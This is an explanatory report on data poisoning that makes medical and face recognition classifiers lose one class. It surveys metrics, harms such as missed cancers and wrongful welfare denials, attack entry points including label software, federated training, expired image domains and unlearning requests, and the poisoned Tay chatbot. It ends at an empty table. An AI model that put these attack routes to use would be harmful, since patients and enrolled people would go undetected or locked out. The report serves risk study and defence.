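# Data poisoning that removes one class from biometric and medical classifiers

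## What it means for a classifier to lose one class

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes a machine learning model's training data, labels or some other part of the training process so that the finished model errs in a way that suits the attacker. The earliest known case, from 2006, involved software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST (2025). Early attacks mostly made a whole system unreliable. A narrower kind removes a single class, so the model stops recognising one person, one disease, or one disease in one group of patients, but works normally on everything else. The class the attacker wants to remove is called the victim class.

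### How a classifier learns, and how to count its errors

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In supervised learning, the usual way to build one, a developer collects examples, labels each with its correct category, and runs a training algorithm that derives the sorting rules from them.

The algorithm starts with a model whose parameters, a large set of internal numbers, are random or come from an earlier model. For each training example, the model computes a probability for every class on its list. A formula called the loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the label, and the algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the highest probability usually falls on the right class, even for images that were not among the examples. The loss function uses the label even when the label is wrong, so if someone has written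 "no finding" on X-rays that show pneumonia, training fits the model to those labels as readily as to correct ones.

To test the trained classifier, the developer runs it on labelled examples kept out of training and counts its predictions in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The table below shows invented counts for 1,000 chest X-rays. The pneumonia row appears twice, once for a clean model and once for a model that has lost the class.

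| True condition | Answer: no finding | Answer: pneumonia | Answer: collapsed lung | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding (940) | 912 | 18 | 10 | 97% |
| Pneumonia (40), clean model | 5 | 34 | 1 | 85% |
| Pneumonia (40), poisoned model | 37 | 2 | 1 | 5% |
| Collapsed lung (20) | 2 | 1 | 17 | 85% |

The last column gives each class's sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of its true members that the model classifies correctly. For pneumonia, the clean model identifies 34 of 40. The false negative rate, the share of true members that the model misses, rises from 15% to 95% after poisoning. Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 images classified correctly, falls only from 96.3% to 93.1% because pneumonia is rare in this sample.

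*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a study of poisoned chest X-ray models, also reports the false omission rate, which is the share of patients cleared of pneumonia by the model who actually have it. In the table, this rate rises from 0.6% to 3.9%. A doctor who looks only at negative results would see about one wrong answer in 26, even though the model now misses nearly every case of pneumonia.

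Many diagnostic models output a score instead of a yes or no, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as disease. A model's sensitivity therefore depends on that threshold, and moving the threshold changes the sensitivity even without an attack.

### Four aims of poisoning

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) distinguish the inputs on which an attacker wants the model to fail from those on which it should behave as before. They call harm to the first group target damage and harm to the second collateral damage. Poisoning attacks with different aims divide the inputs between these groups differently.

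Some poisoning attacks aim to lower a classifier's accuracy on all inputs. NIST calls this availability poisoning, since users can no longer rely on the service, and notes that the usual performance figures tend to expose it. In an early demonstration, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail, and a spam filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages.

At the other extreme, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a classifier that told dogs from fish, adding to its training set a single subtly altered image whose label any expert would accept. In 1,099 trials, each with a different test image as the target, the model misclassified the target every time, while its overall accuracy of 99.5% fell by an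 average of 0.2 points. The set-up favoured the attacker because the part of the model under training had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attack built around particular test images is not expected to carry over to other images of the same class.

A third kind of attacker plants a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes the poisoned model err whenever an input contains it. The trigger can be a small patch on the image, and NIST also cites face recognition work that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Without the trigger, the model gives its normal answers, even for the people and objects the attacker targets.

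An attack that removes a class targets every member of that class, including images not yet taken at the time of the attack, and leaves the other classes alone. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports a vehicle classifier that misclassified about 95% of trucks as cars after some trucks were relabelled as cars in its training data, while its overall accuracy barely changed. The attack used label flipping, which gives training examples wrong labels without changing the examples themselves. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same definition. The corruption of a class is best measured by the relabelled share, the fraction of the victim class's training examples that carry a wrong label. For a rare class, this share can be large even when the wrong labels make up a tiny part of the whole training set.

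The literature has no settled name for the removal of a class. NIST and Cinà and colleagues use "targeted" for attacks on a few chosen inputs, as does *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025). *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) uses the same word for attacks on particular classes. It studies federated learning, in which several sites train one model together by sending model updates instead of their data, and a typical attack in its experiments makes the shared model classify aeroplanes as birds. The closest entry in NIST's taxonomy is subpopulation poisoning, which Jagielski and colleagues introduced and placed between attacks on single inputs and attacks on all inputs. A claim that a defence stops "targeted poisoning" may therefore not cover the removal of a class.

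NIST also separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. The distinction matters for defending the system, but both attacks can have the same outcome for people in the victim class.

### Why the attacker has nothing left to do

A backdoor works only when someone puts the trigger in front of the camera or into the file. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the system receives in use.

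When a classifier has lost a class, by contrast, an ordinary image of that class is enough to cause the error. In the pneumonia example, training has linked the features that pneumonia images share with the label "no finding", so the classifier misreads a patient's unaltered X-ray. The attacker may have left years earlier, may never have had access to the running system, and need not know who the victims will be. Jagielski and colleagues stress the same property in attacks on subpopulations, where the errors occur on natural inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen, and nobody has to alter anything at the time of use.

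Some familiar safeguards don't protect against the loss of a class. Shafahi and colleagues note that an intruder would find it hard to tamper with the picture that goes into a face recognition system at a staffed security desk. Such supervision blocks attacks that depend on a doctored image, but it doesn't help an employee whom the model no longer recognizes. Software that screens incoming images for suspicious patterns doesn't help either, because the images contain none.

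### What counts as a class

A class in a diagnostic model is a label fixed before training. The model has one output for each label and can't give any other answer. People decide where one class ends and another begins, and sometimes the division is rough. Kulkarni and colleagues trained their model on 26,684 chest X-rays marked for "pneumonia-like opacities". To test it on two other collections, they had to merge three of those collections' labels (consolidation, lung opacity and pneumonia) into one, and they counted uncertain cases as negative. Sensitivity for "pneumonia" therefore measures how well a model detects the cases that people chose to put under that label.

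Face recognition used to work much the same way, and some systems still do. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) call these systems closed-set in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition systems. Every person a closed-set system must recognise appears in the training data, and each person is a class. In an open-set system, the people to be recognised are usually absent from the training data, so the model has no output for them. It instead turns a face image into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Training pulls embeddings of the same person together and pushes those of different people apart, and the model can then do this for people who were not in the training data.

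Recognition then becomes a matter of comparison. When a person enrols, the system computes one or more embeddings and stores them as that person's template. The templates of all enrolled people make up the gallery. When somebody arrives, the system computes a fresh embedding and compares it with the gallery, usually, as *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) describes, by cosine similarity:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

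Here a and b are the two embeddings and θ is the angle between them. The score is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In verification, the visitor claims to be a certain person, and the system makes one comparison. In identification, it searches the whole gallery and returns the closest person, or nobody. A match counts only if its score reaches a threshold, as *The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition* (2020) describes. With a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to 60 degrees, two pictures of an employee with embeddings 40 degrees apart score 0.77 and the door opens. At 75 degrees they score 0.26 and it stays shut.

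"Open-set" also has a second meaning. The survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) calls identification open-set when the person in front of the camera may be missing from the gallery, whatever the training data contained. Identification at a staff entrance is normally open-set in both senses, because the employees were not in the training data and strangers also come to the door.

For an open-set system, "losing a class" means that new images of one enrolled person no longer map close enough to that person's template. The cause may be the model, which now maps the images badly, or the template itself. Either way, the false non-match rate rises for that person. This rate is the biometric equivalent of the false negative rate and measures how often the system judges two images of the same person to show different people.

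A class can also be a subgroup within a labelled class. Kulkarni and colleagues changed labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding", but only for patients of a chosen sex, age band or combination of the two. Their main example is children with pneumonia. "Child" is not one of the model's output labels, so no row of an ordinary confusion matrix would show the damage. Seeing it requires computing the false negative rate for children with pneumonia alone.

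A model is more likely to lose such a group on its own when it can easily tell the group's members from other patients. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) describes a test in which a quarter of the positive cases in one group were labelled negative. The harm stayed with the mislabelled group when the groups were easy to tell apart, but that group mostly recovered when they were hard to tell apart, because the model applied to it what it had learned from correctly labelled patients. The group does not need a name. Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance, and they find some of theirs by clustering the model's internal representations.

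### Flooding a class and destroying a class

*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) describes two attacks that target specific classes. The first makes the model assign all or most inputs to a single class, called the supplanter. The second ruins the model's recognition of a victim class but leaves the other classes intact. In the paper's example of a military image classifier, the first attack makes the classifier report birds and aircraft as missiles, which raises false alarms. The second, with missiles as the victim class, makes it miss missiles while still classifying birds and aircraft correctly.

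Flooding and destroying a victim class look quite different on a confusion matrix. Flooding fills the supplanter's column. Nearly every class loses its sensitivity, and overall accuracy collapses. The supplanter's sensitivity stays high, but only because the model gives everyone that answer. Destroying a victim class empties the cell that counts its correct predictions and leaves the other rows roughly unchanged. Zhao and Lao regard this as the harder task, since corrupted examples of one class tend to disturb the answers for others too. This report uses "lost class" only for this second form.

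Mathematically, poisoning consists of two nested optimization problems. In the inner problem, the developer receives training data and looks for the parameters that minimize the model's loss on it. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for corrupted data that will make the trained model fail where the attacker wants it to. To remove a class, the attacker needs data that produces a high error on the victim class and leaves the error on other classes unchanged.

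To measure success, Zhao and Lao use what they call the change-from-target rate. In the terms introduced above it is

loss of the class = sensitivity before the attack − sensitivity after the attack

In the invented table, the loss is 85 − 5 = 80 percentage points. Their printed formula subtracts the earlier value from the later one, which would make every loss negative, but their reported results have the opposite sign. When trucks are the victim class, the change is +51.14%, and classes that the model recognised better after the attack have negative values. The definition here follows the sign of the reported results. Tolpegin and colleagues report the same quantity as "loss in source class recall".

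A class cannot lose more sensitivity than it had under the clean model. If the clean model caught half the cases of a disease, a 50-point drop means that the poisoned model catches none, but if the clean model caught 90%, the poisoned model still catches 40%. The drop is also a net figure, because images that the model newly gets right offset images that it newly gets wrong. It does not measure the effect on other classes, whose sensitivity must stay nearly the same for the loss to be limited to one class.

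Some papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of the victim class that the model assigns to the wrong class the attacker chose. The two measures can differ for the same model. In the table, the poisoned model labels 37 of the 40 pneumonia images "no finding", a success rate of 92.5%, but the clean model had already given five of them that label.

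## What a lost class costs the people in it

The harm from losing a class depends on how people use the classifier's output and on what a person in that class can do about an error. An 80-point drop in sensitivity can delay one person for a few seconds at a locked phone and make another miss the chance of early cancer treatment.

### What makes a classification sensitive

The first consideration is how much a person loses from one wrong answer, and a related one is whether anyone can undo the loss later. An employer can pay back wages, but a tumour missed for two years can no longer be treated at its earlier stage.

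The harm also depends on whether the person can notice the error. Someone wrongly refused by a biometric lock knows at once that something is wrong, though perhaps not what, but a patient wrongly given a normal test result has no reason to question it. People who do notice need an alternative, such as a passcode, a staffed desk or a second doctor, that is available when they need it.

The last criterion is whether the person can change the trait that the system reads. A person can't replace their face the way a bank replaces a stolen card. Enrolling the person again may fix a damaged stored template, but if the model itself is at fault, new pictures may also fail in any system that uses that model.

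A lost class also makes retrying, the most common remedy for a failed check, largely ineffective for the people in it. Suppose a face check wrongly refuses its users 2% of the time and allows three attempts. If the attempts were independent, a typical user would fail all three about once in 125,000 visits, while a person whom the model misses 95% of the time would fail all three on 86% of visits. Real attempts are not independent, since poor light affects all of them, but the difference would still be large.

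The table applies the five criteria to five uses.

| Use | Severity of a miss | Can anyone undo it? | Does the person notice? | Another route | Can the person change the trait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlock | Seconds | Yes | At once | Passcode | No |
| Welfare identity check | Food or income | Partly, with back payments | At once, but not the cause | Another biometric or an official's override, where offered | No |
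| Border gate | A delay, at worst a missed flight | Mostly | At once | Officer at a desk | No |
| Police watchlist | A watched person walks past | Rarely | No, and neither do the police | Officers who know the face | No |
| Cancer screen | Later treatment | Often not | Not until symptoms or the next screen | A human reader | No |

The last column is the same in every row, so the trivial and grave cases differ only in the other four. At the phone and the border, the harm is small as long as there is a working alternative. A border gate typically compares the traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport. If the model is at fault, a new passport doesn't help, and every gate that runs the same model sends the traveller to the officer's queue. This is a nuisance while the desk is staffed, but it is worse if the airport closes the desk because the gates work for nearly everyone else.

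When a police watchlist system loses a class, the harm falls on the public rather than on the person in that class, who benefits. The gallery holds people the police are looking for. If the system has lost one of them, that person walks past the camera and no alert appears, just as if they had never been there. If the gallery also includes missing children, a child the system has lost is the one harmed.

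Some people want a classifier to lose their class. Someone who alters their own photographs so that a commercial search engine can't match them is not harmed by a false non-match, and usually nobody else is either. A false non-match rate therefore doesn't measure harm unless we know who wanted the match.

### Refused at the counter and locked out of work

Several biometric and diagnostic systems have failed particular people without any known attacker. These cases are evidence of how exclusion harms people, but they don't show how often attacks happen.

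India's Aadhaar programme, the world's largest digital identity scheme, has collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 1.4 billion residents since 2009, according to The Wire's *Digital exclusion*. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, anyone who collects subsidised grain must show a ration card at the shop and pass an Aadhaar check. *Aadhaar authentication failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* found that 94,030 ration cards failed the fingerprint check in the first fortnight of December 2017, and that biometric mismatch accounted for 92% of the failures. Of these cards, 5,264, or 5.6%, had also failed in November. A lost class would add to this smaller number of households that fail month after month.

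The Wire describes one such person, a woman named Oram, who said that the machine did not recognise her and that she had tried to enrol again but found it very hard. She noticed the error immediately but could do almost nothing about it. Whatever she died of, she received neither food rations nor her pension in the last 16 months of her life.

Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* reports that authentication failures cluster among farm, construction and domestic workers, whose fingerprints wear down with use, and that the authorities publish no demographic breakdown of failure rates. A whole group could lose access without any official figure to show it. Most of these checks still use fingerprints. Face authentication handled about 15 million transactions in September 2025, compared with roughly 96 million biometric authentications a day.

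The consequences of a failed check have grown. In March 2025, India's central government told the states to biometrically verify every household member listed on a ration card by the end of April, and warned that it might otherwise withhold subsidies and cut grain allocations, according to IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion*. Ngullie (2026), in *The Social and Ethical Implications of Aadhaar in India's Public Distribution System*, reports from fieldwork in Nagaland that Aadhaar has excluded people from rations and does not account for the circumstances of the poorest. Agencies also tend to record technical failures as non-compliance by the citizen, according to IDR's *India's digital welfare system is quietly eroding people's basic rights*. This makes an error harder to correct, because the person must first prove that it happened.

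Pa Edrissa Manjang's case is closer to the loss of a single person from a face recognition system. Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019 and had to pass the app's face checks before he could work. According to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, a statement by Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, he had continual trouble with these checks and lost access to the app in 2021. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that the reason given was "continued mismatches".

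Manjang filed a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. Personnel Today reports that Uber Eats tried to have it struck out, but the judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. The parties settled for an undisclosed sum before a planned 17-day hearing, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software was discriminatory. Uber reinstated him, and he was still working for Uber Eats at the time of the settlement, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

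Uber told the BBC that its checks include "robust human review", but Manjang needed a union, a public watchdog and years of litigation to get a settlement. Few couriers could count on that kind of help. Someone the check rejected because of poisoned data would face the same process and know even less about the cause.

### The patient sent home

In medical screening, people in the lost class go home falsely reassured, unlike a courier refused by a biometric check, who knows he was refused. The harm in screening is therefore easiest to see by counting missed cases.

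Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women for breast cancer and 600 of them have it. A model with a sensitivity of 90% finds 540 cancers and misses 60. If an attack lowers its sensitivity to 10%, it finds 60 and misses 540. The attack adds 480 missed cancers but lowers overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The 0.6% prevalence in this example is realistic. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) also uses that figure to approximate population screening. The 90% sensitivity is generous. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services, followed the women for 39 months, and found a sensitivity of 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the first human reader. A fall from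 54.1% to 10% would add about 265 missed cancers to the example, instead of 480.

Most screening programmes do not rely on the model alone. Suppose a human reader also examines every mammogram and finds 70% of the cancers that the model misses. The reader catches 42 of the 60 cancers missed by the clean model, leaving 18, and 378 of the 540 missed by the poisoned model, leaving 162. The attack now adds 144 missed cancers, 30% of the 480 it would add without the reader.

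That result assumes that the reader finds 70% of the model's misses, whichever model is running and whatever it displays. The figure may be too low for a poisoned model. A clean model tends to miss difficult cancers, while a poisoned model also misses obvious ones, which a person should spot more easily. People and models also differ in what they overlook. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the two disagreed and found that those missed by the AI had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by people.

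But the reader in the example takes no notice of the model, and real readers do.

### When the reader leans on the model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. When a class is lost, the bias takes the form of an omission. The model flags nothing, so the reader looks less carefully.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with prompts from a commercial system, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI had missed 14 cancers in the set. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, their gaze also settled on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

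The unaided figure of 71% is close to the 70% in the example. If the reader in the example finds only 39% of the cancers the model misses, about 37 remain undetected with the clean model and 329 with the poisoned one. Over-reliance on the model would then raise the number of missed cancers the attack adds from 144 to about 293, roughly doubling it, even though a person still looks at every image.

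The study can't establish how large this effect is, because it was a pilot with ten readers and nearly a quarter of its cases were cancers that the AI had missed, a far higher share than a screening reader would see. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advised vendors to minimize missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms on their own. The results support this. Readers tended to overlook what the AI had not marked, but they did check its marks, and when it marked something harmless, they correctly cleared more of these cases with AI than without it (39% against 21%).

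An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested more explicit wrong advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, next to a rating they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated and erred far more often than real products do, and that no patient depended on the readings.

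A poisoned model works normally on every other condition, so doctors who use it daily repeatedly see it being right and come to trust it. They have no warning that it is unreliable for one disease. Even a warning might not be enough. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

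Other studies found no such deference, or found that it did no harm. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, four radiologists reviewed mammograms already read by either an AI or another radiologist. They were about twice as likely to overturn an AI's error as an equivalent error by a radiologist, and they corrected more errors when they knew who had made the first reading (19.1% against 13.6%). But most of the AI errors they corrected were false alarms. In the 52 readings where the first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer, the second reader found it in only 20 (38%). That rate is much closer to the pessimistic version of the example than to the 70%.

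RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, described a more favourable study in July 2025. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. AI support made them more accurate overall, with no evident change in sensitivity. The researchers thought that a low AI score probably reassured the readers and let them move quickly through normal cases. With a sound model, this saves time and does little harm. A model that has lost cancer as a class would give low scores to cancers too, and reassured readers would be more likely to miss them.

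The best evidence in favour of AI support comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women without increasing the rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. Relying on a good model can therefore be justified. But AI support also cut reading workload by 44%, which leaves less human attention to catch errors if the model fails. Some systems have no such human check. One product for diabetic eye disease issues its result without a specialist's review, so every case the model misses goes undetected until it is found some other way.

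The human safeguard may also weaken over time. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so other changes could explain the drop. If the finding holds up, a hospital that switches off a poisoned model can't assume that its doctors will perform as well as they did before using AI.

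### Groups that models already miss

Ordinary diagnostic models can miss disease in one group of patients far more often than in others, even without an attacker. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues made the early case for this in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). They trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in all. For each group, they measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of people with a disease whom the model labelled "no finding".

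In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people who belonged to two of these groups. The models also gave these patients fewer false diagnoses of disease. This suggests a bias towards labelling them healthy, because images that were simply harder to read should have raised both kinds of error. In one of the three collections, the rate of missed disease was instead highest for men and patients over 80, though it contained few patients over 80.

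Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider a false "healthy" potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a misdiagnosed patient still sees a doctor, who may discover the mistake, while a patient the model clears drops down the queue or out of it. They suggest the training labels as a possible cause, since software extracted many of them from clinical reports and doctors themselves underdiagnose some of these groups. Part of the training data may therefore have carried wrong "no finding" labels for particular patients, which is what a label-flipping attacker would try to achieve.

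Later work has found similar gaps in newer models. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, the underdiagnosis rates of the best- and worst-served combinations of sex and race differed by 26 percentage points on one large collection and 12 on another. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. The model detected several conditions about as well as board-certified radiologists, but its miss rates varied more across demographic groups than theirs did. In a Spanish collection, its miss rates for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points on 31 of 48 findings, and by up to 24.1 points.

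Some models show little or no gap between demographic groups. In *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a chest X-ray model missed fluid around the lungs in 13.6% of Asian women, 15.4% of Black women and 15.9% of white women. The NHS study of Google's mammography system found no systematic demographic disparities. Gaps therefore have to be measured separately for each model and disease.

A classifier can miss most cases of rare conditions even without an attack. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 78,946 chest X-rays with 40 possible labels, 13 of them rare. At thresholds set in a standard way, one model missed 86.6% of the rare findings, and 98.3% in the age group it served worst. At those thresholds, an attacker could have removed only the remaining 13 or so percentage points of overall sensitivity to rare findings. Lowering the thresholds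 for the rare labels, without retraining, cut the overall miss rate to 74.1%, but the model then raised about three times as many rare-finding alerts.

A model in this state can also stay in use for a long time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Sánchez, who recounts the episode, explains that nobody had noticed because clinicians see alerts for one patient at a time and can't judge a rate across a whole population. They also get no alert when the model misses a case.

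According to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, cited by Sánchez, NHS Resolution has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor in harm to patients. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the health service in England.

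## Where an attacker could reach the system, and how likely an attack is

Many people handle a classifier's data from image collection to daily use, but most can change only a few examples. To remove a class, an attacker must influence many examples of that class, the model itself or, in face recognition, one stored template. The table lists the points where an attacker could do this.

| Entry point | Who has access | What they need to know | What they could remove |
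|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped or shared images | Owners of websites that a collection links to; people who post their own photographs | Which images developers will download | Usually single cases; a class if they control enough of its images |
| Labels | Annotators, contractors, maintainers of labelling software | The list of labels | A whole class |
| Federated training | Staff or intruders at one hospital | The shared model, which every hospital receives | A whole class, at every hospital |
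| Retraining on feedback | Users whose corrections go back into training | That the developer trains on corrections | A class, if few other users correct it |
| Template updates | Enrolment staff, database administrators | Whose record to change | One enrolled person |
| Pretrained models | The supplier, or anyone who can replace the file | What buyers will use the model for | A whole class, for many buyers |
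| Deletion requests | People entitled to have their data removed, or someone posing as them | Varies from very little to the full model | Single cases or overall accuracy in tests; a class in theory |

### Images and labels

Many public image collections are lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and every developer who uses a list downloads the pictures afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined what happens when the websites' domain names expire and anyone can buy them. In three collections of faces, mostly of celebrities, between 3.7% and 6.5% of the images were on expired domains. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.17% of the images in the largest of the three and 0.61% in another, FaceScrub.

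This attacker needs only the published list. They can't edit the labels, but they can create a mislabelled example by replacing the picture under a label. FaceScrub has about 100,000 images of 530 people, so 0.61% is about 600 images, roughly as many as it holds of three people. Removing one person is therefore conceivable, but Carlini and colleagues did not test it. Their experiment targeted single images. They replaced 1,000 pictures in a copy of a collection of 400 million images and captions, and the model misclassified the chosen image in 60% of trials. Employees who use face recognition at a door are also less exposed than celebrities, because an open-set system usually learns from other people's faces.

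Altered images can remove a whole identity when the attacker controls nearly all of that person's pictures. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021), researchers slightly altered the training images of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The trained model recognised those 50 in only 13.6% of new pictures, compared with over 80% for the rest. Few outsiders could alter that many of someone's photographs, but the person in them might be able to. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) assumes that a user alters every picture before posting it online. Such users usually want the system to fail to recognise them.

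An attacker with access to the labels can remove a class more directly. One annotator among many can mislabel only the examples they receive. But for large X-ray collections, software often assigns the labels by reading radiologists' written reports. Changing its rule for one finding could relabel every report that mentions it, so someone who maintains the software could remove a disease from the labels without opening an image. They would need to know little about the model trained on those labels. A programming mistake in the same rule would have the same effect.

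### Hospitals, users and stored templates

In federated learning, the coordinator never sees the hospitals' data and so can't check it for wrong labels. An attacker needs to control only one participant, which receives the shared model, so the attacker can check whether the attack is working. Tolpegin and colleagues showed experimentally that some participants can damage the shared model's performance on one class for everyone. Rare diseases may be more exposed, since a single specialist hospital could supply most of the cases.

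Some systems keep learning from their users after release. The best-known failure of such a system is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. According to *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), users fed it racist material in March 2016. Within 16 hours it was producing Holocaust denial, and Microsoft shut it down. A diagnostic model that retrains on doctors' corrections has far fewer users, and they are easier to identify. But if few doctors correct the model on a particular disease, one doctor who always marks that disease as absent could supply much of the feedback on that class.

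A face recognition system may also update a person's template with newer pictures. Anyone who can edit the record, or choose which pictures go into it, can cause non-matches for that person without knowing anything about the model. The damage is limited to that person, but each person is a whole class in face recognition.

### Models from outside

Developers often download or buy a model that someone else trained. Face recognition systems typically use three such models in sequence. A detector finds the face, an antispoofing model checks that it belongs to a live person and is not a printed photograph, and an extractor computes the embedding. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in complete face recognition systems, tested 20 combinations of these models against 15 attack scenarios and found that one compromised model can compromise the whole system.

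Their attacks let an intruder who wears a trigger pass as an enrolled person. They did not study attacks that make the system miss someone, but these should be easier in one respect, because an impostor has to get past all three models, while a genuine employee is kept out if any one of them fails to recognize them.

A supplier can poison the training data or edit the model's parameters directly, and every customer receives the altered model. To remove a particular class, the supplier must know or guess what customers will use the model for. That is easy for a finished pneumonia detector. It is harder for a general image model that each hospital trains further on its own patients' data, and correct examples in that data may also restore the class.

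### Requests to delete data

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask an organisation to delete their data, and this may extend to the data's influence on a trained model. Retraining the model without the deleted data is the safest way to comply, but it can require too much computation. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, a set of methods that remove the influence of chosen examples, often by adjusting the existing model.

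*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks that consist only of a deletion request from attacks that begin during training. In the second kind, the attacker contributes harmful examples together with others that cancel their effect. The model passes its tests, and the harm appears only after the attacker asks the developer to delete the cancelling examples. Checking that those examples were in the training set doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker did put them there.

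Unlearning requests can also do great damage in the laboratory without earlier poisoning of the training data. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) submitted requests to unlearn between 10 and 100 altered images that had never been in the training set. With full access to the model, their most damaging requests cut its accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes, where random guessing would score 10%. When the attacker could only query the model's loss on chosen images, accuracy still fell to 8.5%. In the main experiments, the attacker also had some of the training data and knew which unlearning method the developer used. The researchers tried six checks, and none could filter out disguised requests without also blocking many legitimate ones.

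A collapse this large would be easy to notice in use. Huang and colleagues also define a version of the attack that targets one class, but these results concern overall accuracy. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) raises the possibility that a user with ordinary access could make a model forget part of one class by altering 100 images of another class before requesting their deletion. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier work in which deletion requests made a model misclassify specific samples, and *FedMUA* (2025) extends such targeted attacks to federated learning.

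An attacker might be able to remove a class from a closed-set face recognition system by posing as an employee and asking the company to delete that employee's data. The company's normal deletion procedure would then remove the class, so the attacker would need no knowledge of machine learning. To prevent this, the company would have to check who is asking as well as what they want deleted.

### The 2026 analysis of health care AI

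Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues applied much of this research to medicine in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (January 2026). They reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to construct eight attack scenarios, but ran no attacks. The typical attacker in these scenarios is an insider, such as a radiology technician, pathology employee or research coordinator, who can add or change data as part of the job but can't touch the model's code or the running system.

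The table gives the number of poisoned examples and the success rates that they drew from the earlier studies.

| Type of model | Poisoned examples | Success rate | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
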